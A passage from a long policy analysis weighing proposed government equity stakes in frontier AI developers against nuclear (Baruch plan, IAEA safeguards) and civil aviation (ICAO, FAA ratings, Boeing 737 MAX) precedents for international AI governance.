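Trump likes the general idea but has never published a plan of his own. On 5 June he told reporters that public stakes in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reports that he also said he was speaking to the companies about a partnership, which surprised some of them. By October he was telling *TIME* "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

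Anthropic took a different approach in October with a fund that commits 5% of its shares to public benefit, the same percentage as in OpenAI's offer. The government would have no ownership, votes or claim on the money.

| | OpenAI's proposal, as reported in July | Sanders bill | Anthropic's October fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the company | 5% of each leading US developer | 50% of each large AI company | 5% of Anthropic |
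| How the shares are obtained | Donation | Compulsory tax | Voluntary commitment |
| State's votes | Not settled | Half of every class of share | None |
| State's board seats | None reported | As many as its shares allow | None |
| Who benefits | The US public, through a government fund | The US public, through payments and services | Public benefit purposes |

No government stake in a frontier developer had become public by 1 December, and CBS News's list of government holdings does not include one. Attention had by then moved to Nvidia, whose chips most developers use. In November Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in the company, as quoted in Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*. But he had told CNBC that he worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. A government that sets export rules for chips knows things about Nvidia's future sales that other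 investors do not.

### What 5% would pay

At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of the roughly 341 million US residents. A fund that paid out 4% of its value every year would distribute $1.7 billion, or $5 per person.

The amount rises if OpenAI's value rises or other companies join. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn. Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a half share in all the companies covered by his bill would be worth $7 trillion, which puts the whole group at about $14 trillion.

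| Holding | Value of the fund | Per resident | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $205 | $8 |
| 5% of every company in the Sanders bill | $700 billion | $2,050 | $82 |
| 50% of every company in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |

Sanders would pay out 5% of the fund each year, and his office bases its estimate of more than $1,000 per person on that rate. Alaska's fund, the usual model, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. But it holds more than $89 billion for about 740,000 people, or around $120,000 per resident. OpenAI's offer would start the national fund at about a thousandth of that amount per person.

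These payments also need cash, and shares produce none until the company pays a dividend or the fund sells. Under the Sanders bill, the fund's half of Marlow would be worth $2 billion, so a 5% distribution would come to $100 million a year. Marlow pays $80 million in dividends, of which the fund would receive $40 million. To cover the rest, Marlow would have to raise its total dividend to $200 million, more than its profit after tax. The bill bars any distribution that would require the fund to sell shares, so it isn't clear how the public would get the full 5% from companies that are still spending heavily to grow.

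### What 5% could decide

If the US government took a stake in OpenAI on the same terms as its Intel stake, it could decide very little. It could choose when to sell, within limits, and how to spend the proceeds, and it could vote against the board if a proposal threatened the agreement itself. It could not appoint a director, read the test results of an unreleased model, delay a launch, or make the company spend more on security.

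Removing the promise to vote with the board would have a limited effect at OpenAI. A 5% holder can sometimes tip a close vote at a company with many small shareholders, but OpenAI's foundation legally controls the business. The Next Web notes that a government stake might require OpenAI to renegotiate the foundation's control, and any real power for the government may come from that renegotiation. Without special rights gained that way, the government would have less influence over a release as a shareholder than it had in June, when it persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 without owning a stake.

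### Arguments for and against a stake

The best argument for a stake is that the public would gain if AI companies become enormously valuable, even before they make taxable profits. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list on the stock market, but only people with savings to invest will be able to benefit by buying shares. Donated shares would also cost the Treasury nothing.

The government's gain on Intel does not mean another holding would do as well. Intel's shares rose amid a broad rally in chip stocks, according to Axios. The government had also bought at a discount, and its officials then helped find customers for Intel. Governments can also collect money without owning shares. Since January 2026, the US has required part of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China as a condition of the export licence.

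Supporters also hope that a stake would win public consent. AI is unpopular in the US, and some industry leaders think it would be less so if everyone shared in the wealth. Investors who spoke to Axios said OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt. One who has money in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. A payment of $5 a year seems unlikely to change many minds, particularly among people who expect AI to take their jobs. Sanders wants a stronger form of consent, in which the public could slow AI down, and that requires more votes than OpenAI has offered.

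A stake could also give the government information, but only if the terms provide for it, which Intel's do not. Under the Sanders bill, government-chosen directors would see board papers, which might include a developer's safety tests. Every quarter, the commission would publish how it voted, but its reports could leave out confidential company information, so officials might learn of a dangerous model while the public did not.

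The main objection is political favouritism. DeHaven argues that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, and that owning part of one team gives it a reason to help that team win. Lutnick's work on Intel's behalf shows that this can happen even with a passive stake, because a cabinet secretary can still make phone calls for a company when the government has promised not to vote its shares. OpenAI's plan partly answers the objection by giving the government the same percentage of each leading developer. The government would then have less reason to favour one of them, but it would still have a reason to favour them all over companies outside the fund, such as smaller developers and foreign ones like Cohere. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) adds that even a small stake would give Washington a financial motive to help the companies grow.

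Taxpayers could also lose money, and the risk is greater if the government buys the shares than if it receives them free, because then it could lose what it paid. Sanders's office claims that the companies would bear any losses, but this is true only of the purchase cost. If share prices fell by half, the fund would lose half its value and its payments would shrink, when people might already depend on them. A government that owed its citizens a yearly AI dividend would also find it harder to let a large developer fail. The Sanders bill forbids the fund to bail out AI companies, but Congress could still do so with other money.

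Cronyism is harder to guard against. Intel gave the government shares shortly after President Trump demanded its chief executive's resignation, and OpenAI made its offer while the administration was holding back its new model. The timing doesn't prove a bargain in either case, but a company could reasonably conclude that giving the government shares leads to better treatment. Financial disclosures show that Trump also holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, which makes the problem worse. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently, but DeHaven thinks the appearance is damaging even if that is true.

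A law could reduce the danger by setting the same terms for every company and ruling out private deals. The Sanders bill does this. It also bars commissioners from owning AI shares and lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The limit on removal may not hold because, as Thomas has pointed out, presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

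The bill would also be costly for the companies' existing owners. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, described it as seizing property, and David Sacks called it a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026). Sanders replies that AI companies built their models on the collective work of humanity, so the public is taking back a share of what it helped to make. That may justify the initial tax, but the bill would also take half of any shares a company issued later. If Marlow raised $100 million from new investors, the fund's holding would grow by $50 million at the expense of the other owners. This would give Marlow a strong reason to borrow instead, or to raise less money. A 5% version of the rule would take $5 million, which is one reason developers might accept a small stake but fight a large one.

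## Nuclear energy, where ownership was rejected and inspection adopted

The Sanders bill would give one government half of every large AI company. In 1946, advisers to the US State Department went much further on nuclear energy, recommending that an international body control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Governments could not agree on that plan, and over the next 25 years they settled on rules and inspections instead. The IAEA, the nuclear agency that OpenAI has cited as a model for its forum, carries out the inspections.

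### The argument for international ownership

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) argued that inspection would fail without ownership. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five-member group that wrote it. One member, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Three others were executives at private companies, including Monsanto and General Electric, so they were not obvious supporters of public ownership.

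The proposal began as an attempt to design an inspection system. The common assumption at the time was that countries would promise not to build atomic bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. But making fuel for power stations involves many of the same steps as making bombs. A country mines uranium, then either enriches it, which means raising the share of the isotope that splits most easily, or puts it in a reactor to make plutonium. An inspector who finds such a plant has learned little, because what matters is how the owner intends to use the product.

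The inspectors would therefore have to follow the material everywhere. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that one large enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. They doubted that able people would want such a job, and thought that an agency that only inspected would fall behind the people it was inspecting, because inspectors can't search for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Inspection would also do nothing to reduce rivalry, since each country would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

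Under international ownership, inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions. If only an Atomic Development Authority could legally mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules. Barnard and colleagues called such a violation a "red light", and wanted it to be visible early enough for other countries to respond. The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, according to the extract in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It would also run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would know at least as much as anyone who might try to cheat.

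Countries and companies could still do the safer work, such as using radioactive material in medicine and running small research reactors. They could also run power stations on fuel that the authority had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues expected about half of all nuclear power to come from the authority's own plants.

Ownership in this plan was a way to get information and to stop countries racing each other, and had little to do with profit. It could stop a race only because the owner would act for all the countries. The plan treated production by a national government as just as dangerous as production by a company under that government's control. By the same reasoning, a US government stake in Marlow would not reassure China and might alarm it.

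### Why the Soviet Union refused

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), was slightly more flexible about ownership. The authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of the dangerous activities, and would license and inspect the rest.

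Baruch was much stricter about punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance and to stop any country from vetoing them, although the UN Charter gave each of the five great powers a veto. He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The US would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working.

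Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, wanted to begin with disarmament. He proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, according to a telegram from Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow. Each government asked the other to take the larger risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb project while the US still had bombs. It could also expect to be outvoted in an authority where most members were friendly to the US and it had no veto. Gromyko's proposal would require the US to destroy its bombs before anyone could stop other countries from building them.

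Better terms might not have secured Soviet agreement. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had helped to run American science during the war, had predicted that the American lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

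The plan for international ownership failed because the leading country would not give up its advantage first and the other would not agree to stay behind. Governments therefore never found out whether international ownership would have worked.

### Technology in return for inspection

President Eisenhower tried a less ambitious approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. By then Britain also had the bomb, and it was too late to keep nuclear technology under one authority. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity. Countries that wanted the material would have a reason to accept checks on how they used it.

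The IAEA's statute came into force in July 1957, but at first the agency could inspect only projects that it had supplied or that governments had asked it to inspect. It never became the large store of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, because the US and other suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. Its first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors.

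The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, gave the agency a much larger job. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed countries with that technology to share it. The US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons for the time being, but those that joined had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

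The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) describes how a committee of the IAEA's board then worked out what inspection would involve. The committee produced a model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), which still forms the basis of the system.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The international authority controls them | States and companies own them |
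| Enrichment and plutonium plants | The authority runs them | States and companies run them, under inspection in countries without weapons |
| Existing bombs | The US disposes of them once controls work | Five states keep them and promise to negotiate |
| What counts as a warning | A dangerous plant that the authority does not run | Missing material, or material and plants that a state has not declared |
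| Punishment | Fixed in advance, with no veto | Up to the Security Council, with a veto |

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that check whether a country has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. The country starts by declaring to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. It also provides the designs of its plants and reports each later change.

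The agency then checks the country's accounts much as an auditor checks a company's. If a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find only 89.5 kg, the missing half-kilogram may be a measurement error or a theft, and they cannot tell which from the numbers alone. This uncertainty is tolerable at a small plant, but a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg.

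Inspectors also visit the plants, where they count and weigh containers, take samples for laboratory analysis, and read the records. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show if someone has opened a container. Bunn's *International Safeguards* lists material accounting and this kind of containment and surveillance as the system's basic tools.

To decide how much missing material is serious, the agency uses a unit called the "significant quantity". According to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the agency defines this as roughly the amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. The 80 kg of uncertainty at the large plant would therefore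 be ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because a country that had prepared in secret might need only weeks to turn the metal into a bomb.

Some critics think the 8 kg threshold is too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a country with little expertise would need about 6 kg of plutonium to build a 20-kiloton bomb, roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. A country with a lot of expertise would need only 3 kg. If these estimates are right, a country could build a bomb with less plutonium than the agency is trying to detect. The threshold is at least a specific number that people can debate.

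If a country breaks its agreement and does not put things right, the IAEA's 35-nation board can declare it in non-compliance. Under Article XII.C of the statute, the board "shall report" the non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but it has some freedom over when, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out. The council can then impose sanctions if nine members vote for them and no permanent member vetoes them. The IAEA can withdraw its own technical help, but it cannot impose sanctions or close a plant.

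### What inspectors missed and what they could not stop

Iraq showed that a country could pass inspections and still have a weapons programme. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with wider powers from the Security Council found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly at the same site that routine inspectors had been visiting. One of its methods was a form of magnetic separation that the Americans had used during the Second World War and abandoned as inefficient. Few people had thought to look for it, which is close to what Barnard and colleagues had predicted.

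The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A country that adopts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. This largely fixed the weakness that Iraq had exploited, but only in countries that adopted the protocol, which is voluntary.

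Soon after North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the US froze the programme for several years. When that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows a country to leave on three months' notice, so North Korea could gain nuclear expertise as a member and then withdraw.

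Iran is the hardest case for the system and remains unresolved. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A 2015 deal suspended those sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear work. The US left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded the limits, and the sanctions returned in 2025.

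On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the US soon joined, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Until then the agency had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

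Iran then stopped the IAEA from inspecting the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and on 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new penalties. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who called the referral "an exercise in futility". Baruch had insisted on removing the veto because he feared it would be used to block penalties.

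By mid-November the agency still could not locate the uranium or rule out that Iran had diverted some, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief repeated that inspectors could not return until the agency condemned the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. Trend's *Iranian MP says allowing IAEA chief into country would threaten security* reported that a member of the Iranian parliament's presiding board had said parliament was seriously discussing leaving the treaty.

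Iranian officials argue that inspections help Iran's enemies choose targets. The argument is convenient for a country with something to hide, but attacks have twice followed findings by the International Atomic Energy Agency, so other governments may also wonder whether it is safe to let inspectors in. Inspection works only if a country expects to be better off allowing it.

Despite these failures, the system may have achieved a good deal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today only nine do. Most countries that joined the treaty have kept to it. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to inspections, because many countries that could have built a bomb, such as Germany and Japan, also had American protection and faced strong American pressure not to build one.

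### Governments kept their nuclear industries

The IAEA did not replace state ownership within countries. The US, which had proposed international ownership, put its own nuclear material under federal ownership in 1946 and did not let private companies own it until 1964. Today the French state owns EDF, which runs all of France's nuclear power stations, and the Russian and Chinese industries are also state-owned. Private companies own most American reactors, but a federal law has limited their liability for accidents since 1957. Without that limit, few investors would have funded the industry.

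Inspection and ownership met different needs. Inspection reassured other countries that a reactor was not feeding a weapons programme, and it worked the same way whether a ministry or a private company owned the reactor. Public money paid for plants that cost billions and took many years to build, and it let governments decide how much nuclear power they wanted. A government that joined the IAEA still had to decide who would own and pay for its reactors. The nuclear precedent is therefore weak evidence that an international forum makes a state stake unnecessary.

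Ownership also did not always keep technology secure. The British and Dutch governments were among the original owners of Urenco, a European enrichment company founded in the early 1970s, and a treaty between Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany governed its work. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, nonetheless took centrifuge designs from one of its Dutch subcontractors and used them to help build Pakistan's bomb. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

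### How far the analogy applies to AI

In OpenAI's version of the analogy, countries would get AI technology if they joined a forum and followed its rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered much the same bargain to countries without nuclear weapons, and this part of the analogy applies best to AI. A country such as Kenya might well accept rules on security and misuse in return for reliable access to the best models.

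The nuclear version of this bargain depended on suppliers acting together, but at first they did not. India tested its first nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for sales. An AI forum would need similar agreement among suppliers, because a country that disliked its terms could turn to Chinese models. The Indian test also illustrates the danger that Ho and colleagues saw in sharing frontier AI widely.

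However, the treaty requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to submit. In AI, the US and China have most of the leading developers, so they are in the position of the nuclear powers. A forum that copied the IAEA closely would inspect Kenya's data centres, but it would inspect Marlow's only if Washington volunteered them. That would do little to promote safe conduct or restrain a race, the main reasons to want a forum.

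Safeguards also address a narrower question than the one most people ask about AI. Inspectors check whether someone has diverted material to weapons, not whether a reactor is safe. The IAEA publishes safety standards, and countries review each other's safety records under a separate convention they negotiated after Chernobyl, but national regulators decide whether a reactor may run. Marlow's doubtful model is more like an unsafe reactor than like missing plutonium, and the IAEA cannot shut down an unsafe reactor.

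The largest difference between nuclear energy and AI is in the material. Barnard and colleagues thought control was feasible because nobody could make a bomb or a reactor without uranium, which is found in useful amounts in relatively few places. They wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. AI has no close equivalent to uranium. The nearest is advanced chips, which are physical, expensive and made by few companies, so checks on AI training would probably have to start with them. But a trained model is a file, which can be copied without removing the original. A plant's accounts may show a loss if someone steals plutonium, but an inspector who counted Marlow's models after someone copied one would find nothing missing.

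AI also has no equivalent of the 8 kg figure that would stay useful for long. Thomas's threshold of 10^26 computing operations serves a similar purpose for a regulator. But while 8 kg of plutonium can do no more today than it could in 1972, developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some next year.

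Supporters of an AI forum can reasonably reply that the IAEA also started small and gained powers as governments saw what it lacked. But it gained them slowly. Twenty-four years passed between Baruch's speech and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol six years after the discoveries in Iraq. AI can change a lot in six years. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT, was about a month old six years before Altman's article in the *Financial Times*.

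## Civil aviation, where access to airspace backs common standards

Altman's July article cited aviation safety rules as a model for an AI forum. In 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed international ownership of the main air routes, two years before Barnard and colleagues recommended it for the world's uranium. Other governments rejected the idea and agreed on common technical rules instead. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that maintains those rules, cannot punish countries that ignore them, but those countries' airlines may lose access to foreign airspace.

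### The plan for an international airline

In January 1944, Australia and New Zealand agreed that an international authority should own the aircraft and operate the services on the main routes between countries, while each country kept its domestic flights. They wanted to prevent another war. D. G. Sullivan of New Zealand told delegates at a conference in Chicago that rivalry between private and national interests in the air would eventually cause one, according to *World Aviation*, a Press Association news report from that November. Arthur Drakeford of Australia argued that supervision and sanctions would be easier to apply if every country shared in the ownership.

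The US had decided against the plan months earlier. Adolf Berle, an assistant secretary of state, gave his reasons to two Australian officials on 22 June. One of them, McVey, reported in *McVey to Bruce* (1944) that Berle expected support only from countries that had been overrun in the war or had little aircraft industry of their own. Berle claimed that American airlines had carried 80% of the world's international air traffic before the war, and said Congress would oppose anything that reduced that share. He also wanted to keep a large aircraft industry for defence. The Soviet Union also opposed the plan, and by September China apparently did too, according to DFAT's *Commonwealth Government to Fraser* (1944), a cable in the archive of Australia's foreign ministry.

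Representatives of 54 nations met in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Conference*. When the plan came up on 8 November, Brazil moved an amendment that endorsed international ownership as an objective but called it premature. France and Afghanistan supported the original plan. The amendment passed on a voice vote. Drakeford told his government in *Drakeford to Forde* (1944) that a number of other states had dissented, but the Press Association reported that only Australia and New Zealand voted against it. Voice votes are not counted, and Drakeford had some reason to make his support look wide. France then asked for a trial on a single route, but the chairman ruled the request out of order.

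The United States, then the leading aviation power, refused international ownership of aviation in 1944 because it had an industry to protect. Two years later, as the leading nuclear power, it proposed international ownership of atomic energy. Its position in AI is closer to that of 1944, since it has an AI industry that earns money abroad. A plan for international ownership of frontier AI would probably attract countries without frontier developers, much as Berle predicted for aircraft.

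### What the Chicago Convention set up

The main fight in Chicago was between the US and Britain. The Americans wanted airlines to be free to compete. The British feared that the huge American fleet would take over, and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never really settled this, according to Regroup Playbook's autumn 2026 essay *Look to the Skies*, and countries have mostly traded landing rights in bilateral deals since then. Delegates found it much easier to agree on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences. The result was a body that set safety and operating standards by common consent, close to what Berle had forecast in June. That body, ICAO, formally came into existence in April 1947.

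Under the Chicago Convention, each country controls the airspace above it, and a foreign airline needs permission to run a scheduled service there. The convention's 19 annexes contain ICAO's standards on subjects such as airworthiness and accident investigation. A council of member states adopts the standards by a two-thirds vote. A country that cannot or will not meet a standard may depart from it, but must notify ICAO of how its own rules differ, and ICAO informs the other members.

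Mutual recognition can make opting out of ICAO standards expensive. Members must accept the certificates another country gives to pilots and aircraft if that country's rules meet the ICAO minimum, but may refuse them if the rules fall below it. Without mutual recognition, a Kenyan airline that flew to ten countries might need ten sets of papers for each plane. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) cites China's aviation law, which accepts foreign crew licences on the condition that the issuing country's rules meet the ICAO minimum.

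A country can also have good rules but no one able to apply them. Since 1999 ICAO has audited whether national regulators do their job, and it publishes the results. Its most serious finding, a "significant safety concern", means a country may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports or air traffic control properly. ICAO can then offer help, but it cannot fine the country or ground an aircraft. CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 ICAO described countries' enforcement of the rules of flight as "inconsistent". ICAO's legal committee proposed remedies including a guidance document and a platform where countries can notify each other of violations.

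### How the US and the EU enforce the standards

The penalties come from national governments and the EU. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating other countries' regulators in 1992, seven years before ICAO began its audits. It places a country in Category 1 if its oversight meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country, however well run, cannot start or expand services to the US. In April 2025, the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

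ICAO audited Thailand in early 2015 and announced a significant safety concern that June. In December, the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating, and it did not restore the rating for almost ten years. The FAA cited a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for carrying hazardous goods, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Thai Airways, which had flown to New York and Los Angeles, could not resume US flights during that time.

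Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017, but the FAA did not change Thailand's rating. The FAA began a reassessment in November 2024 and made 36 findings that Thailand had to correct, according to CAPA's *Thailand regains Category 1 safety rating from US FAA*. At the end of the final assessment, held from 10 to 12 March 2025, an FAA official and the head of the Thai regulator, CAAT, signed a record that Thailand had dealt with all 36 findings. The FAA restored Category 1 in April. The United States had applied a penalty that was not available to ICAO, and kept it in place for more than seven years after Thailand had satisfied ICAO.

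The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. The European Commission bases its decisions on international standards, notably ICAO's. By June 2026 the list covered 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries whose regulators the EU considered inadequate, according to the Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). That month the Commission removed Kyrgyzstan's airlines, which had been on the list from the start. Trager and colleagues describe how experts from four countries went to Kyrgyzstan after an ICAO audit in 2016 to help fix a significant safety concern. But the ban lasted another decade, and the Kyrgyz regulator suspended five of the country's 12 airlines as part of its effort to end it, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026).

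This kind of pressure works on countries whose airlines want to fly to America or Europe. An airline that flies only at home, or to neighbours with equally weak regulators, loses little if it is denied access.

The rules also apply regardless of who owns the airline. Thailand's government owned most of Thai Airways when the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating. Britain, France and India all had state-owned airlines for decades, and Australia bought Qantas in 1947. These governments wanted control over routes and jobs, but they still needed ICAO's rules for their planes to fly abroad. Outside ratings may matter more under state ownership, because a government that both owns and regulates an airline has a reason to go easy on it.

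### How much safer flying has become

The rate of fatal airline accidents fell by almost 40%, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012 to 2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021 to 2025, according to Willie Walsh, head of the airlines' trade association IATA (quoted in Transportation Today, *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*, 2026). Fatal accidents are now so rare that a few crashes can change a year's figures. IATA (2026) counted eight among 38.7 million flights in 2025, with 394 deaths on board, up from 244 the year before.

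Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, and they credit the improvement partly to the ICAO system. But ICAO did not open until 1947, and in the decades that followed, jet engines replaced less reliable piston engines and weather forecasting and navigation improved greatly. Trager and colleagues concede that national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports account for much of the direct effect on safety.

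Several groups share the credit for making aviation safer, as the history of collision-warning equipment shows. Engineers developed it, and Congress required it on large airliners in the US after two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. American airlines had to have it by the end of 1993. ICAO's worldwide requirement, which took effect in 2003, spread a measure that the US had already adopted. Insurers also had reason to push for safety, since they pay for crashes and can charge a careless airline more. ICAO probably makes much less difference in the US than in countries such as Thailand and Kyrgyzstan, where it probably matters most because a bad audit gives ministers a reason to hire inspectors.

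### The Boeing 737 MAX

When a manufacturer designs a new aircraft, the regulator in its own country does most of the checking. Other regulators usually accept the result after a lighter review. Few of them have the resources to repeat the work, and the FAA had a reputation as the best regulator in the world.

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases, flight-control software received false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand how powerful the software had become during development. Boeing had also left the software out of the pilots' manual. Other countries relied on the FAA's approval, so its mistake affected them too.

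After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the US on 13 March. Mutual recognition had failed to keep a dangerous aircraft out of the air, but each country could still ground it without permission from the FAA or ICAO. The EU then did its own review and let the MAX return in January 2021, two months after the US.

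Google's proposal that countries accept each other's approvals of AI models would have the same weakness. If CAISI passed Marlow's doubtful model, other countries would admit it based on that approval. They could ban it later only if they had testers who could recognise the problem, and a ban would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. If the US government also owned 5% of Marlow, other countries would have another reason to doubt CAISI's approval.

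### Certifying countries' AI rules

Trager and colleagues, a group of 12 that included two Microsoft employees, propose applying aviation's combination of common standards and national penalties to AI. Their plan, which Maas and Villalobos reviewed, would certify whole countries and set trade barriers against those that fail. A new International AI Organization would issue certificates to countries with adequate laws on AI and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version, developers would need a licence to train a model using more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of Thomas's threshold. Data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not serve unlicensed developers.

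Members could refuse products made with uncertified AI and stop selling chips to uncertified countries. In the strictest version, a country would have to adopt these restrictions to keep its own certificate, so punishing uncertified countries would become the default instead of something each government had to find the political will to do.

| | Civil aviation | The plan for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | ICAO's council | The new organization, with national regulators |
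| Who inspects companies | National regulators | National regulators, or the organization if a country asks it to |
| Who audits countries | ICAO and, separately, the FAA | The organization |
| Penalty | Some countries restrict airlines | Members restrict trade in AI products and perhaps chips |
| Must members apply it? | No | Yes, in the strictest version |

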